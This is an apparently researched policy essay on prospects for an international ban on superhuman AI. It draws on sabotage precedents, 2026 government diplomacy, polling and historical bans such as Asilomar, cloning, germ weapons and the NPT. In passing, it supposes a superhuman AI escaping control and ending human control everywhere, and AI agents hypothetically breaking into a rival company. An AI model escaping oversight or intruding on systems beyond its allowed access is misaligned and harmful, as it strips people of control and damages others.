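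Past attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its programme in secret, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

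Unlike Iran and Iraq, the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop a rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if it became clear that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States took that kind of risk in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

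It would also be hard to know when to attack. Aerial photographs can show how many missiles a country has, but tests of AI ability are imprecise, and two governments could interpret the same results differently. A nervous government might bomb a data centre that was training a weather model. If a treaty set limits, both sides would at least know what would provoke a response, so sabotage is more useful as a penalty for breaking a ban than as a replacement for one.

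### Governments at the end of 2026

No government with a leading AI industry has offered to stop. On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt opened a debate in Britain's House of Lords on an international moratorium. In his speech in that debate, *Superintelligent AI*, Clement-Jones (2026) complained that ministers were regulating the use of AI but not its development. He said this approach would fail with superintelligence, because a regulator can't supervise the use of something more intelligent than the regulator.

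The government's minister in the debate, Baroness Lloyd, referred to a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has yet to ratify. When peers returned to superintelligence on February 3, another minister, Lord Leong, promised to "legislate where necessary" without stifling innovation, as Hansard (2026) records. He said the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months, against red lines that include self-replication and deception, but he didn't offer a moratorium. Like other backbenchers' bills, the one Alex Sobel introduced in September will probably fail unless the government supports it.

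At the United Nations General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for restraint but wanted every country to license AI companies and halt work on recursive self-improvement. Countries give up very little by signing a declaration of principle, especially if they have no company close to building superhuman AI.

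At home, Trump has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29 he and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Auditors could help with a future halt by checking whether companies have stopped. But the accord's December deadlines concern how companies supervise their work, and don't restrict what they may build.

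The Sanders-Casar bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The Democrats then won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. A ban on superintelligence has little chance of getting either before he leaves office in January 2029, unless a new incident changes his mind. Casar's idea of a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement might attract more votes, though Trump could veto that too.

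### China and the talks with America

China is publicly more open to international rules. Its leaders say that AI should stay under human control and that countries should cooperate on safety, and in 2025 they proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). None of these positions limits what Chinese companies may build.

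The September summit produced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. A treaty on superintelligence would need a definition that both sides read the same way, and Trump's habit of using the term for every kind of AI will make that harder to achieve.

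Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he hoped to exchange standards for testing models and warnings about risks with China (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

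Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI differ. The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a general agreement on safety. Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

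An incident channel is still worth having. In the two-country model, a country stops only if it expects its rival to stop, and officials who have never exchanged a warning about AI have little reason to expect that. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July 2026, for example, a prompt explanation could have kept the Chinese government from treating it as an American attack. But a government can admit to an accident without giving up anything it wants, so neither side will learn much from the channel about whether the other would keep a ban.

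### What voters say they want

Most American voters support a ban when pollsters describe one to them. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on February 19 and 20. It asked whether they agreed that the development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed.

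The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 60. The wording is a better reason for caution. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentions safety, science and public support but no costs. The statement leaves out what America should do if China refuses to stop, and whether voters would accept a longer wait for medical treatments. The institute also campaigns for the policy it asked about. The result is at least consistent with an earlier poll by the institute, cited by Roussel and colleagues, in which 64% thought superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

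In another question, 73% of Trump voters chose a vision of AI in which humans stay in charge, and 14% chose the alternative, fast development with few rules. This question was also loaded, because the first vision included protecting children and privacy. Still, the result suggests that Trump's opposition to regulation goes further than his voters want.

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 69% of US adults supported banning the development of sentient AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. It surveyed 3,500 people between 2021 and 2023, and opposition to building such systems grew over that time. But in 2023 one in five respondents believed that some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Some supporters of a ban may therefore want to protect humans from sentient AI, while others may want to protect the AI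 itself. These groups would disagree about what to do with a sentient AI built illegally.

Politicians can't infer how people will vote from their agreement in a poll. Transformer found that AI didn't seem to decide votes in the 2026 midterms, except in some local races and ballot measures. A senator who opposed a ban could probably still win re-election unless many of the 69% who agreed in the poll cared about it more than about prices or immigration.

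### Bans that scientists kept

Lord Clement-Jones offered the Lords a hopeful precedent, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. Only about two dozen countries signed it at first, and it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, though he said every country had signed within two years. The treaty has still worked extremely well. But chemical companies could make substitutes for the banned gases, so a country that obeyed gave up little, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. If superhuman AI would bring military dominance, a country that obeyed a ban would have no substitute.

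In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried, for example, that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. A laboratory that ignored the request might have made a discovery first, but it would have risked its reputation and its public grants. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

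Researchers soon had a financial motive to break the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was competing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier the government hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the results and began again with an approved carrier.

Asilomar is a good model for ending a halt in steps. Researchers could work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and they relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. AI developers can test small models before large ones, but a weak model may not show how a much stronger one will behave. The biologists also had to persuade a fairly small group of people who mostly relied on public money, whereas the AI companies that ignored the 2023 pause letter had investors and competitors.

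A more recent biological case looks closer to superhuman AI. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror life, organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Mirror bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants whose immune systems failed to recognise them. The scientists said nobody should create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells.

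The promise not to make mirror bacteria has the same form as the proposed prohibition on superintelligence, because it covers something that doesn't exist yet and puts the burden of proof on the builder. It also allows useful work, since chemists can make mirror-image molecules for drugs without making a living cell. But the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and hardly anybody would make money from them. Researchers have not yet had to keep this promise while a rival was months from success and investors were waiting.

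### Cloning and AI persons

Human reproductive cloning is a better precedent for a ban on AI persons. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning of humans. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, after its members failed to agree on a treaty, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but never provided evidence.

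Few people had much to gain from cloning a human. A clone would offer no military advantage, and most infertile couples had other options. The method was also inefficient and dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Someone who wanted fame might still have tried. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, which violated a widely shared scientific norm. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

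A country that built an AI person would probably gain little power over its rivals, so it would have less reason to cheat than with superhuman AI. However, the model's argument for restraint would no longer apply, because the harm would fall mainly on the AI person, and a selfish government would not count it. A ban would therefore have to rest on moral conviction, as the ban on cloning does.

A ban on creating AI persons would probably be harder to enforce than a ban on human cloning. Cloning needs a woman willing to carry the pregnancy and a doctor willing to help, and a genetic test can confirm the result. Creating an AI person might need only a small team of programmers, and no test could settle whether they had made a person. A company that sells artificial friends could also profit from each small step towards an AI person, whereas it could not sell partial progress towards a human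 clone.

Countries that disagreed about machine minds might quarrel over them. Fernandez and colleagues list geopolitical instability among the four main risks of conscious AI, and they consider ideological disagreement as one of its causes. If one country gave certain machines rights and another sold the same machines as appliances, the first might accuse the second of slavery. A ban adopted before such machines existed would avoid that quarrel, if the two countries could agree on what it covered.

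### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet planners hoped to have weapons that their enemies no longer had, and some apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too.

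In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed.

This is the most discouraging case for supporters of an AI ban. A major power broke the treaty for well over a decade and continued after the work had killed its own citizens. The risk of an accident that hurts its own people may not be enough to make a government stop.

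The United States had ended its own germ-weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. It could risk being wrong about whether the Soviet Union would stop too, because it still had nuclear weapons. In terms of the two-country model, falling behind would have done it little harm. Falling behind on superhuman AI might do a country enormous harm, so a government would need far better assurance that its rival had stopped. It could get some of that assurance because the largest training runs are hard to hide, whereas a germ laboratory can look like a vaccine factory.

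### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has done better, although the weapons it covers are much more valuable. It forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now.

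A government that breaks the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to build nuclear weapons may gain protection from invasion, and a few have tried to build them. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But most countries that could have built a bomb didn't, partly because the United States or the Soviet Union promised to defend them and partly because their neighbours didn't build one either. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991.

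The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that countries will accept inspectors in commercially valuable plants, and that a ban can slow the spread of a weapon for decades despite some cheating. AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few complicated factories. Non-nuclear countries might also accept a limit on AI in exchange for a share of its benefits, as they accepted the treaty partly to gain access to nuclear power.

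However, one violation of a ban on superhuman AI could be much worse than one more country getting nuclear weapons. Other countries can deter North Korea from using its bombs, but if prohibitionists are right, a single superhuman AI that escaped control could end human control everywhere. By that standard, a ban that limited superhuman AI to nine countries, the number that now have nuclear weapons, would be a failure.

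The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons, and it didn't require inspections of their nuclear sites. Superhuman AI doesn't exist yet, so no country would have to give up a weapon it already had. But a ban would restrict the United States and China most, and each would have to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.
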